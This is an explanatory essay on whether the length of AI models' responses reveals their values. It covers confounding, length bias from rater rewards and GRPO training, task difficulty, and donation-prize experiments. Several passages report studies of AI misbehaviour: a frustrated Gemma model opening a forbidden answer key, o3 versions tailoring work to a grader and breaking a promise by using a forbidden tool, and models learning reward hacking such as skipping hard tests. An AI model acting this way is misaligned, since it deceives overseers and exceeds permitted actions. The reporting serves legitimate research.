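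It is easy to get b wrong. In this invented example, a model writes three kinds of text for each of five causes. The causes have utilities from 0 to 4, estimated from the model's choices between them. Each entry is the average word count over many runs.

| | Chess club (0) | Library (1) | Youth orchestra (2) | Food bank (3) | Eye clinic (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 125 | 110 | 125 | – | – |
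| Press release | – | 355 | 340 | 355 | – |
| Grant abstract | – | – | 605 | 590 | 605 |

Within each row, the model writes the same number of words for the least and most preferred causes and 15 fewer for the one in between, so b is zero once the regression includes the task. Across all nine entries, however, length and utility have a correlation of 0.71, and the best straight line rises by 120 words per point. Someone who saw only those two figures would wrongly conclude that the model writes more for the causes it prefers. The overall correlation appeared because the eye clinic happened to need a grant abstract, while the chess club only needed a thank-you note. The youth orchestra's texts run from 125 to 605 words, although its utility is 2 in every row.

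Pooling the figures could also have hidden a real preference if the model's favourite causes had mostly needed thank-you notes, which are short.

Something similar may explain the modest correlation that Nahum and colleagues found between reported motivation and token count. Task category explained 68% of the variation in the models' motivation ratings. The models tended to report high motivation for coding tasks and lower motivation for repetitive ones, such as counting to a billion. The correlation with token count pools all the categories, so much of it could come from differences between kinds of task.

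Bean and colleagues recommend measuring confounding factors separately and adjusting for them. A researcher could record how long each kind of text runs when the prompt mentions no cause, then subtract that figure. It is simpler still to give the model the same task twice and change only the outcome. The difference between the two answers is then

length₁ − length₂ = b × (u₁ − u₂) + (e₁ − e₂)

The terms m and t cancel because they were the same both times. The errors average out over many pairs, as long as they are unrelated to the outcomes. If the outcomes are 2 points apart and the average difference in length is 6 words, b is 3 words per point, regardless of the task's difficulty or genre.

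But the outcome has to be separate from the subject of the text. The abstracts for the hospital and the shelter fail this condition because each is about its own cause. A better design would request an abstract about a library's leaking roof in both cases, and change only whether the hospital or the shelter receives a donation if the entry wins.

Even then, a model may infer that more than the beneficiary has changed. Lin describes a study of shopping decisions in which researchers raised a product's price from $5 to $8, and the model assumed that competitors' prices had changed too. A model that reads about a donation to a hospital might similarly infer that the competition is more formal and its entries longer. Researchers can state the competition's rules in both prompts, but Lin warns that stating such background details can give them too much weight.

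The method also requires a lot of data. If answers to one prompt vary with a standard deviation of 100 words, comparing 100 answers with another 100 gives a standard error of about 14 words, so a true difference of 5 words would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the error to 2.5 words takes 3,200 answers to each prompt. As Lin points out, repeated answers from one model aren't like answers from thousands of independent people. They can establish b for that model on those tasks, but b has to be estimated separately for other models.

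Holding the task fixed removes any preference for the task itself from the comparison. Suppose a model likes writing poems and writes long ones. If each task has a single utility, the task's own effect on length (t) and the effect of the model's preference (b × u) always change together, so no amount of data on length can separate them. This method can therefore show whether a model writes more for an outcome it favours, but not whether it writes more because it enjoys the work.

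### Three tests for states that affect behaviour

Researchers who study frustration in models have a similar problem, since a model can write frustrated sentences without being in any lasting state that affects what it does. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, propose tests for whether a model is in such a state. They use "functional welfare" for dispositions that resemble signs of high or low welfare in people and animals, and that vary with the model's representation of how well it is doing at its goals. The definition doesn't require consciousness.

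Critics of such research object that developers shape both the model and the signs of its welfare, so a developer can train a model to sound content and then cite its answers as evidence that it is. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that if training can change one sign without changing the others, there was never a stable state behind that sign, and if all the signs change together, training has changed the state itself. This reply counts against using length alone as an indicator of value, because boosting the stop token can shorten answers without altering the model.

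Jhaveri and colleagues tried these tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The first test is convergence, which requires independent signs of a state to move together. The researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, then had another model rate the frustration in its final reply from 0 to 10. On ordinary requests, the rating averaged 4.58 after four rejections and 0.33 in matched conversations without them. Gemma's own reports and readings from inside the network also moved towards distress. However, which situation appeared worst depended on the sign, so the researchers counted this as a partial pass.

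The state should also predict behaviour outside the setting that produced it. After seven rejections, Gemma misbehaved on 65% of opportunities, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, mostly because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. The internal readings predicted this misbehaviour, but the frustration rating based on Gemma's text did not. Rejection had no effect on a separate arithmetic task, so the evidence again only partly meets the requirement.

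The last test is for models that researchers have trained to change the state. A model's calm replies stay in the conversation, and they alone might keep it calm. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore gave the original Gemma and the retrained versions the same conversation histories. One version, trained partly on neutral accounts of its own correct solutions, misbehaved 48% of the time, compared with 65% for the original. They counted this as a pass, although the retrained versions also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, which suggests that most of the change had little to do with rejection.

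For length, the first two tests largely repeat convergent and criterion validity, but the test of identical histories adds something new. The opening of an answer can make the rest longer, since a first paragraph that announces five points commits the model to writing all five. Suppose a developer has trained a model to favour hospitals, and it now writes longer abstracts for them. The developer could give the old and new versions of the model the same first 200 words of a hospital abstract and compare how much each adds. A difference couldn't come from the opening, but it might still come from a general habit of writing more, so the developer would need to repeat the comparison with an abstract for the shelter.

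### Length as a measure of compliance

Length can be a good measure of one thing and a poor measure of another, even on the same task. Suppose a user adds "please go into detail" to a request. If the answers reliably get longer and the extra words contain relevant detail, then length is a fair measure of whether the model has complied, but this is not evidence that length tracks the model's preferences.

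In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used matched prompts and found that an appeal to work hard lengthened grant abstracts by about 14 words. Promising an outcome the model ranked high, rather than one it ranked low, added only about 5. The appeal also served as a control, because if it had not lengthened the abstracts, the task might have left the models no room to write more.

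Length is an imperfect measure even of compliance, because a model may be unable to produce what the user wants. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested several models, most of them now old, by requesting texts of 100 sections and repeating each request five times. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words, about 5% of the target, with a standard deviation of 326. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped after two sections every time and averaged 176 words, less than 1% of the target, with a standard deviation of only 3.

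## How training, settings and task difficulty determine length

Researchers would usually like to remove two terms from the regression above, a model's usual response length (m) and the number of words a task adds or subtracts (t). Most of what determines these terms is unrelated to whether a model favours hospitals or animal shelters. Training strongly influences a model's usual length. It can also lengthen answers on one topic more than on another, which is harder to remove.

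### From raters' choices to longer answers

Developers train most chatbots partly on human judgements. People rate or compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use the results to train a separate reward model to predict which answers people will prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Raters tend to prefer longer answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for the model that wrote them, their position on the screen and eleven other features. No other feature was as strongly associated with the ratings. The difference was smaller, at 1.84 points, later in the conversations,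 where people compared two answers from the same model. Raters also tended to judge longer answers more factual.

The 60% win rate mentioned earlier for a response one standard deviation longer comes from a different group, users of the comparison website Arena. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* estimated it from about 115,000 votes, holding judged accuracy and formatting constant. By the same estimates, an answer with a perfect accuracy score beats a similar one that scores 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. The average user therefore valued an extra standard deviation of length slightly more than those three points of accuracy. About 9% of users preferred shorter answers.

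A reward model that predicts such votes well has to learn the preference for length. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, so if people pick the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the longer one needs a score about 0.4 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) is about 0.4. A toy version of the resulting reward is

reward = quality + c × length

Suppose c is 0.2 points per 100 words. A 300-word answer with a quality of 7 scores 7.6, while a 600-word answer with a quality of 6.5 scores 7.7, so training favours the worse answer.

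Reinforcement learning then turns a small bonus into a lasting change. Developers usually limit how far the model can drift from its original behaviour, with a setting called β. In the standard theory, the best policy under that limit multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β). If quality is unrelated to length, and the lengths of the model's answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the average length rises by

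c × s² / β

If c is 0.002 points per word, β is 0.1 and s is 60 words, answers become 72 words longer. The calculation does not include the subject of the answer or who benefits from it.

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues showed how much of the reward in early systems came from length. They trained versions of Llama-7B, a small model, on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of questions with long answers, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. They then grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. These increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of general conversations and 53% on technical questions, where the original answers were already close to the maximum length.

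Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a score based only on how close an answer was to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original in 56% of simulated comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. The judges were language models, which may have had a length bias. But length alone can't explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave longer text and won only 48% of the time. The researchers suggest that the limit on how far the model could drift from the original ruled out repetitive padding, so the model had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

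This kind of training can easily make responses longer. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is easier for a model to produce surface features that raters like than to reason better.

### Attempts to correct the bias

Developers have known about length bias for years, and many now try to remove it. Singhal and colleagues tried balancing the training data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On the WebGPT dataset, this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Before balancing, the model had apparently learned little from those data except to score longer answers higher.

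Newer reward models have been better corrected for length bias, with mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, it compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct one of about 171, and then with a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model would pick the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer ones picked it less often, probably because their developers had overcorrected.

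So we can't assume that c is positive in a current model. Without access to the reward model, an outside observer doesn't know whether training made answers longer or shorter.

Removing the bonus for length can also change other behaviour. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for every token. The highest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty seems to have caused these changes. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score it badly, which may explain why the model stopped hedging.

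Length penalties in training complicate any comparison between models. If one model writes less about hospitals than another, its training may have penalized length more heavily, and that penalty could also have changed how confident or careful the model sounds when discussing them.

### How reasoning training changes length

Reasoning models also train on problems whose answers software can check, such as mathematics questions. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model of this kind, wrote longer answers as training went on, and many researchers took the growth as a sign that the model was learning to reflect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that some of the growth could come from the arithmetic of the training method.

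The method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each problem. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Correct answers usually have a positive advantage and incorrect ones a negative one. GRPO then averages over the tokens in each answer, so the push on a single token is roughly

advantage / number of tokens in the answer

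A correct answer with an advantage of +1 gets a push of +0.002 on each token if it is 500 tokens long, but only +0.0005 if it is 2,000 tokens long, so training favours short correct answers over long ones. For incorrect answers with an advantage of −1, the pushes are −0.002 and −0.0005, so the longer answer is penalised less per token. A model that often fails at some kind of problem can therefore drift towards long answers there, even though no one has rewarded length.

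Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped incorrect answers from growing steadily longer by removing the division by length. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a small Qwen model trained with GRPO wrote longer answers when it was wrong than when it was right.

Another method, DAPO, averages by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this gives more weight in the update to either the correct or the incorrect answers, whichever are longer. It concludes that neither way of averaging is fully satisfactory.

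The loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise, can determine whether a model's answers get longer or shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen model twice and changed only the loss function. GRPO made the answers longer, while a related method, GSPO, made them progressively shorter. Both methods divide by length, which favours short correct answers, but this effect is stronger in GSPO because it discards more of the incorrect answers from each update. When they added harder mathematics problems to the training data, GSPO lengthened the answers instead.

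Developers can also penalise length explicitly, and the shape of the penalty matters for the question of whether tokens cost a model anything. Liu, Yin and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and used the following penalty on long ones:

penalty = min(0, 0.3 × (L_max − L_buffer − L) / L_buffer)

L is the length of the answer, L_max is the maximum length allowed, and L_buffer is the width of the range just below L_max in which the penalty applies. For one of their models, L_max was 4,096 tokens and L_buffer was 512. The penalty was therefore zero up to 3,584 tokens, then rose linearly to 0.3 points at 4,096. Neither a 600-token answer nor a 3,000-token answer was penalized.

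The earlier calculation inferred a 45% higher value for the hospital by assuming that every word is penalized equally. That assumption would fit the penalty Lamparth and colleagues used, but this one doesn't penalize extra words at any ordinary length.

### Settings and instructions

Training gives a model a usual response length, which developers and users can then change. A developer can put instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message and the user often can't see. An instruction to answer simple questions briefly and complex ones fully would create differences in length between topics that look like the model's own preferences. Even a general appeal to work hard lengthened the grant abstracts in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

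Instructions can change an answer's style enough to affect which model people prefer. *The Value of Personalization* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a short description of a simulated user's tastes in length and other features. The paper estimated that the user would choose the new answer over the original one 68% of the time.

Some products have separate controls for response length. OpenAI introduced a verbosity setting for developers with GPT-5 in 2025, alongside a setting for how much the model reasons. Anthropic offers the effort setting described earlier. A study that reports only the model's name therefore omits settings that could easily account for a difference of 190 words.

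Raising the effort setting doesn't always produce better work. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what the characters in a story believe. On complex questions, results were worse when models used more thinking tokens or a higher effort setting. One Qwen model did best with a cap of 2,000 thinking tokens on one set of questions and 1,000 on another. The cap therefore reduced the model's effort if we measure effort by tokens, but increased it if we measure by accuracy.

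Settings are an especially serious problem in logs from real products, because the developers of a hospital's assistant and an animal charity's assistant may have chosen different settings.

### Difficulty and uncertainty

Harder problems lead to longer reasoning. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) gave four models 21 kinds of logic puzzle at four levels of difficulty, keeping the rules the same across levels. The table shows the average number of tokens, with the percentage of puzzles solved in brackets.

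| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4,154 (84%) | 10,180 (70%) | 17,274 (58%) | 19,862 (6%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 (77%) | 20,633 (53%) | 27,038 (45%) | 36,787 (0%) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10,257 (70%) | 19,033 (45%) | 23,104 (21%) | 23,609 (0%) |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 (77%) | 29,714 (56%) | 43,751 (41%) | 61,307 (1%) |

All four models used the most tokens on the hard puzzles, which they almost never solved. Treating token use as a measure of preference would imply that every model liked these puzzles best. Berdoz and colleagues also found that the models spent many of the extra tokens on checking, and that the same model could solve the same puzzle with either focused or rambling reasoning.

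*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with and without special training for reasoning wrote more on problems that models more often got wrong. Models also tend to use more tokens on problems that take people longer. According to *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), earlier work on seven kinds of reasoning task found correlations of 0.34 to 0.89 between the number of tokens models used and the time people took.

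Some of that agreement could come from long questions, which take people longer to read and may also give a model more to work through. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removed the effect of prompt length from both measures before comparing them. This was sensible because item length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. A clear relationship remained for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B.

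*Performative Thinking?* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on the step-by-step records of a route-finding algorithm. The length of the models' own intermediate steps followed the complexity of the problem only loosely. These networks learned from one narrow kind of record, so the result may not apply to commercial models. But it suggests that difficulty is one of several influences on reasoning length, and that subtracting an estimate of difficulty won't leave a measure of preference alone.

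In the grants example, a hospital's budget may be harder to summarise than a shelter's. If so, the model could reason for longer about the hospital because the task is harder, as it does with a large puzzle.

Uncertainty can also lengthen the visible answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions with correct answers of at most three words, and told them to be as concise as possible. They counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4 gave verbose responses about half the time on average, Mistral-7B 74% of the time, and Llama-3-70B 14%. In one case, a model was asked about the size of a dataset and replied that it was very large, when the correct answer was 3,029. Other responses repeated the question or listed several possible answers.

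Zhang and colleagues call this *verbosity compensation* and compare it to the way people hesitate when they are unsure. On all five of their datasets, models were more uncertain when they gave verbose responses, as measured by the models' probabilities or by disagreement between repeated answers. Verbose responses were also less accurate, by almost 28 percentage points on questions about research papers. These models are old, and newer ones may pad less when they are unsure, but a model might write more about the hospital because it knows less about hospitals, which is the opposite of what a long answer naturally suggests.

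Padding also appears when the prompt contains hardly any information. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, wrote 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, and tested 76 models on them. Some asked for a single fact or one line of code. Others were close to meaningless, such as a row of punctuation marks or the word "help", where a good reply is a short request for clarification. For each prompt they wrote the shortest sufficient answer and counted the extra characters:

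excess = max(0, length of the response − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The typical excess length differed between models by a factor of ten or more. Some models responded to an empty prompt with long text. On coding questions, the excess tended to be explanation and formatting.

This measure is attractive because it subtracts the length that the task needs, but it works only when people can agree on the shortest sufficient answer. No one could write the shortest sufficient abstract for a hospital's grant application, for example. Borisov and colleagues rewrote or dropped prompts on which they couldn't agree.

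### Genre and the position an answer takes

A model learns the customary length of each genre from the texts it trains on. Raters' preferences then adjust that length. *The Value of Personalization* found that the advantage of a response one standard deviation longer rises from 60% to 66% on some kinds of prompt, so raters' preference for length varies by task.

The position an answer takes can also affect its length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, after adjustment for the model and the post. It probably takes more words to explain to someone why they were wrong than to agree with them.

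### Models that write for the grader

Training may also teach a model something about the grader, the person or program that scores its answers. The model could then choose the length of its answers to get a high score, which would be easy to mistake for a preference for the task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this possibility in a joint project of OpenAI and the AI safety testing group Apollo Research. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model is hard to tell apart from one that simply does what its developers want as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

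To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, written to look like ordinary articles and textbooks. In one set of documents, graders rewarded one way of writing a loop in code and users or developers preferred another. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and measured

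gap = share using style A when the grader wants A − share using style A when the grader wants B

where the other party always wants the opposite style. A large positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The test covered versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that contained no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against developers, so the model had not just become more obedient to anyone who stated a wish.

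A further experiment tested whether the model would keep a promise. It promised a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool, but then could not finish the task without it. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents had described graders that reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they had described graders that reward honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Someone who saw only the 9% result might well have concluded that the late version values honesty.

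These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the released o3 may behave differently. The trend still matters for length because graders often reward thorough answers, and a model could learn to expect this. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on Redwood Research's blog, argues that reward is only one of several similar things a model might come to pursue, and that some of the others are at least as plausible.

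A model can also do what a grader rewards without having any concept of a grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a blog post by Højmark and colleagues about the same research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, which it could have learned as a narrow rule. A habit of writing long answers could also be a narrow rule.

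The same method could test whether a model's length comes from reward-seeking or habit. One copy of the model would get documents describing graders that reward long grant abstracts and users who want short ones, and a second copy would get documents with these preferences reversed. If the model seeks reward, the first copy should write longer abstracts than the second. If length is only a habit, both copies should write abstracts of about the same length. If each copy wrote the length its users wanted, that would count against both explanations.

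### When length bias cancels

A bias that affects all of a model's answers equally is fairly harmless when the researcher compares the model with itself. If training added 100 words to every abstract, the hospital abstract would be 190 words longer than the shelter abstract with or without the added words. If training instead made every abstract 30% longer, the original lengths were about 469 and 323 words. Training would then have increased the difference from 146 words to 190 but left the ratio unchanged. Nobody outside the company knows which case is closer to the truth, so a careful study would report both the difference and the ratio.

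A bias that depends on the topic doesn't cancel. Suppose a model originally wrote 400-word abstracts for both animal charities and hospitals, and training lengthened the first by 5% and the second by slightly more than 50%. The abstracts would then be roughly 420 and 610 words long. Repeating the experiment a thousand times would give the same result, because the bias is as stable as a real preference would be.

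The evidence suggests that length bias varies. In the ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed, an extra standard deviation of length added 1.68 points more in conversations about controversial topics. This effect also rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. Length bias varies in reward models too. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five of them, which almost eliminated the average correlation between reward and length across a set of general requests. But when they compared answers to the same request, four of the five now favoured shorter ones. On school mathematics, all five favoured longer answers to the same problem.

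Even a uniform bonus per word can lengthen some kinds of text more than others. The increase is c × s² / β, where s is the standard deviation of length before training. With the earlier numbers, a kind of text with a standard deviation of 60 words gains 72 words, and one with a standard deviation of 100 words gains 200. If abstracts for hospitals originally varied more in length than abstracts for shelters, the same bonus would lengthen the hospital abstracts more.

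Asking for the same text and changing only who receives a donation, as suggested earlier, removes most of the other influences on length. But the word "hospital" still appears in only one prompt, and raters may have rewarded longer answers to prompts that mention hospitals. A researcher could check for this by adding a prompt that mentions the hospital but gives it nothing, for instance one that describes it as across the street from the library with the leaking roof. If the responses to that prompt are just as long, the model is responding to the word rather than to the benefit.

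### Whether a trained habit can be a value

A more general objection to reading values into length is that a habit produced by training can't be a value of the model's own. On this view, if a model writes at length because raters liked long answers, or because GRPO divides by the number of tokens, the length seems to be evidence about the raters or the formula.

Everything a model is disposed to do comes from training, including its honesty and its refusal to help with crimes. If dispositions that came from training couldn't be values, no model could have values, and there would be nothing to measure. People also get many of their values from parents and teachers, who reward some behaviour and discourage other behaviour, and we don't usually say that those values belong to someone else.

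The reply is right about origins, but it shows only that a trained habit *could* be a value. A value concerns outcomes beyond the answer itself, so a habit of writing long answers should count as evidence of a value only if it depends on what the extra words are likely to achieve.

A researcher could test that by telling the model that shorter abstracts have usually won this competition. If the model wrote more for the hospital because it wanted the hospital to win, the extra length should disappear, and the model might even cut the hospital's abstract more carefully than the shelter's. If the hospital's abstract stays 190 words longer, habit is the better explanation. A model that shortens both abstracts equally may just be following advice, so the researcher would need to look for a difference in how it treats the two causes.

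Passing this test still wouldn't show which outcome the model favours. The late version of o3 responded to consequences, but the consequence was the grader's approval. A model might cut the hospital's abstract carefully because it expects graders to look for concern about sick children. The researcher would have to vary the model's beliefs about the grader separately from its beliefs about the competition.

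The strongest case for treating a trained tendency towards length as a value is probably that it can reflect thoroughness. Singhal and colleagues found that training on length alone improved answers by more than extra length could explain, which suggests that a model can learn something broader from a crude reward than to write more words. If a model trained this way also checked more facts and ran more tests on its code, even when the visible answer is one line, we could reasonably say that it values thoroughness. But it would presumably be just as thorough for the shelter, so this value couldn't explain why it wrote more for the hospital.

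## Experiments that change who benefits from the work

If a model works harder for outcomes it prefers, we should be able to see this by giving it the same task twice and changing only the promised outcome. ChatGPT users tried something similar in December 2023, half as a joke. A programmer who posts on X as thebes offered the chatbot tips for a good answer. According to Search Engine Journal, answers were 6% longer than usual for a promised $20, 11% longer for $200, and 2% shorter when thebes ruled out a tip. Windows Central's *ChatGPT will provide more detailed and accurate responses* reports that each figure was an average of only five answers. If the length of single answers varies by about 15%, an average of five varies by about 7%, so much of this pattern could be chance.

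Users were also complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy, and some wondered whether it had learned from human writing to slow down in December. Rob Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a drop of about 5%. Reports conflict on whether others could reproduce this result. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* describes a re-test by the researcher Ian Arawjo, who used statistics better suited to skewed lengths and found no difference. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reports that others had reproduced it.

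Even if both effects were real, they would be weak evidence of what ChatGPT values. A date in December doesn't benefit anyone, and ChatGPT can't spend a tip. It may just have learned that people write more when someone pays them well.

### Writing for a prize the model prefers

Zhou and Ackerman ran a much more careful test in June 2026. They first built a separate utility ranking for each of seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model made thousands of forced choices between hypothetical outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas, saving 1,000 people of a particular religion, or enacting a policy. Zhou and Ackerman then fitted a Thurstone model to the choices, using a method Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2025.

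The rankings were very consistent. On average they predicted 94% of the choices the researchers had kept out of the fitting, and saving more members of a group almost always scored higher than saving fewer. But some of the rankings were odd. GLM-5.1 put saving one artificial intelligence slightly below saving one cockroach. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a blog post about the same research, notes that the models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Presumably no developer intended such rankings, so it matters a good deal whether a model would act on them.

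To find out, Zhou and Ackerman had the models write essays, grant abstracts, postmortems (reports on what went wrong in a technical incident) and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition. If the model's text won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or bottom third of that model's own ranking. For example, a model might write an essay in favour of replacing street parking with bike lanes, with 60 giant pandas as the prize. The subject of the text has nothing to do with who benefits, so this design meets the condition that the invented grant abstracts did not.

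There were 75 pairs for each combination of model, task and kind of outcome, or 8,400 in all. A panel of three language models compared the two texts in each pair, in both orders, without seeing the prizes. It called more than half of the pairs a tie. Each percentage below is the share of untied pairs in which the text from the prompt with the named feature won.

| Feature of the prompt | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems | Translations | All tasks |
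|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome (vs dispreferred) | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Appeal to work hard (vs no appeal) | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer (vs "skilled") | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome (vs no outcome) | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made almost no difference. The text for the preferred outcome had an overall win rate of 51.2% (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%, which includes an even split). Counting ties, it won about 24% of all pairs and lost about 22%.

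The other three comparisons used the same tasks and judges. To test an appeal to work hard, both prompts offered the same prize, a healthcare intervention at a children's hospital, but one ended by asking for the model's maximum care and effort. In the comparison of roles, the prompt ended by calling the model either a skilled or a world-class essayist, translator and so on. The third used harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained models to reject, such as research into bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups. Some models refused to write for these, and Zhou and Ackerman removed the refusals before judging. The remaining texts were worse than those from a competition with no sponsor.

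The word counts follow a similar pattern. The table gives the average difference in words and leaves out translations, whose length depends mostly on the original.

| Feature of the prompt | Essays | Grant abstracts | Postmortems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome (vs dispreferred) | +0.3 | +4.7 | +1.6 |
| Appeal to work hard (vs no appeal) | +17.0 | +14.4 | +66.4 |
| Harmful outcome (vs no outcome) | −15.0 | −20.0 | −24.6 |

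This table omits the comparison of roles because Zhou and Ackerman reported no large difference in length for it. The judges still preferred the "world-class" essays almost three times out of four, an improvement that measuring effort by length alone would have missed. The only change that stood out was the use of more rare words, and the rest of the improvement seems to have come from many small changes.

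### Allowing for many comparisons

Zhou and Ackerman also tested each model on each task separately, which makes 28 tests per comparison. Even if the promised outcome made no difference, each test would have a 5% chance of appearing to show an effect. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%.

They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. With 28 tests, the rate for each is 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. After this correction, a preferred outcome improved the text in none of the 28 tests, while the appeal to work hard improved it in 25 and calling the model world-class improved it in 10.

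The correction makes real but small effects harder to detect. Each test had 300 pairs, of which about 140 would typically remain after excluding ties, so a model would have needed to win roughly 63% of those to pass. None of the 28 results can rule out a win rate of, say, 55% for one model on one task. The overall average is better evidence against a small effect, since it uses all the pairs and the upper end of its interval is 53.6%.

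Grant abstracts were 4.7 words longer for preferred outcomes, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.5 words. This difference would be significant if it were the only one Zhou and Ackerman had examined, but they tracked 59 features of the texts and report that no difference between preferred and dispreferred outcomes survived correction. Judging from the interval, chance would produce a gap this large about 0.13% of the time. That is slightly above the corrected limit for 59 features, about 0.08%, but below the limit if we correct only for the 16 features that the paper lists for this comparison. So the models may really have written slightly longer abstracts for outcomes they preferred.

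Even so, the effect would be tiny. The two outcomes in a pair were on average 2.18 points apart on the models' utility scales, so b, the number of extra words per point of utility, is about 2.2 for grant abstracts and about 0.1 for essays. At 2.2 words per point, the 190-word difference between the abstracts for the hospital and the animal shelter would require outcomes about 86 points apart, but the largest difference in the experiment was 4.23 points.

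### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences that don't affect writing could still affect other behaviour. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked at three other kinds of behaviour in five models from two companies, which they chose not to name. Many of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

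There were 72 possible recipients of donations, covering many kinds of work. Each model chose between the recipients in all 2,556 pairs, and did so five times. Each model also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single answer. For every model, that ranking had a correlation of 0.91 or 0.92 with the ranking from its paired choices.

In separate conversations, a simulated user then asked which of two recipients to donate to. The models' recommendations correlated with their own preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the user asked how to divide $100,000 among the 36 recipients, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

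These figures are high partly because asking for advice is similar to asking for a preference. In both cases the model names one of two recipients, and the request for advice acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the model to use its own taste. The result still matters to users, who could receive slanted advice without knowing it. But recommending one recipient takes no more work than recommending the other, so the result isn't evidence about effort.

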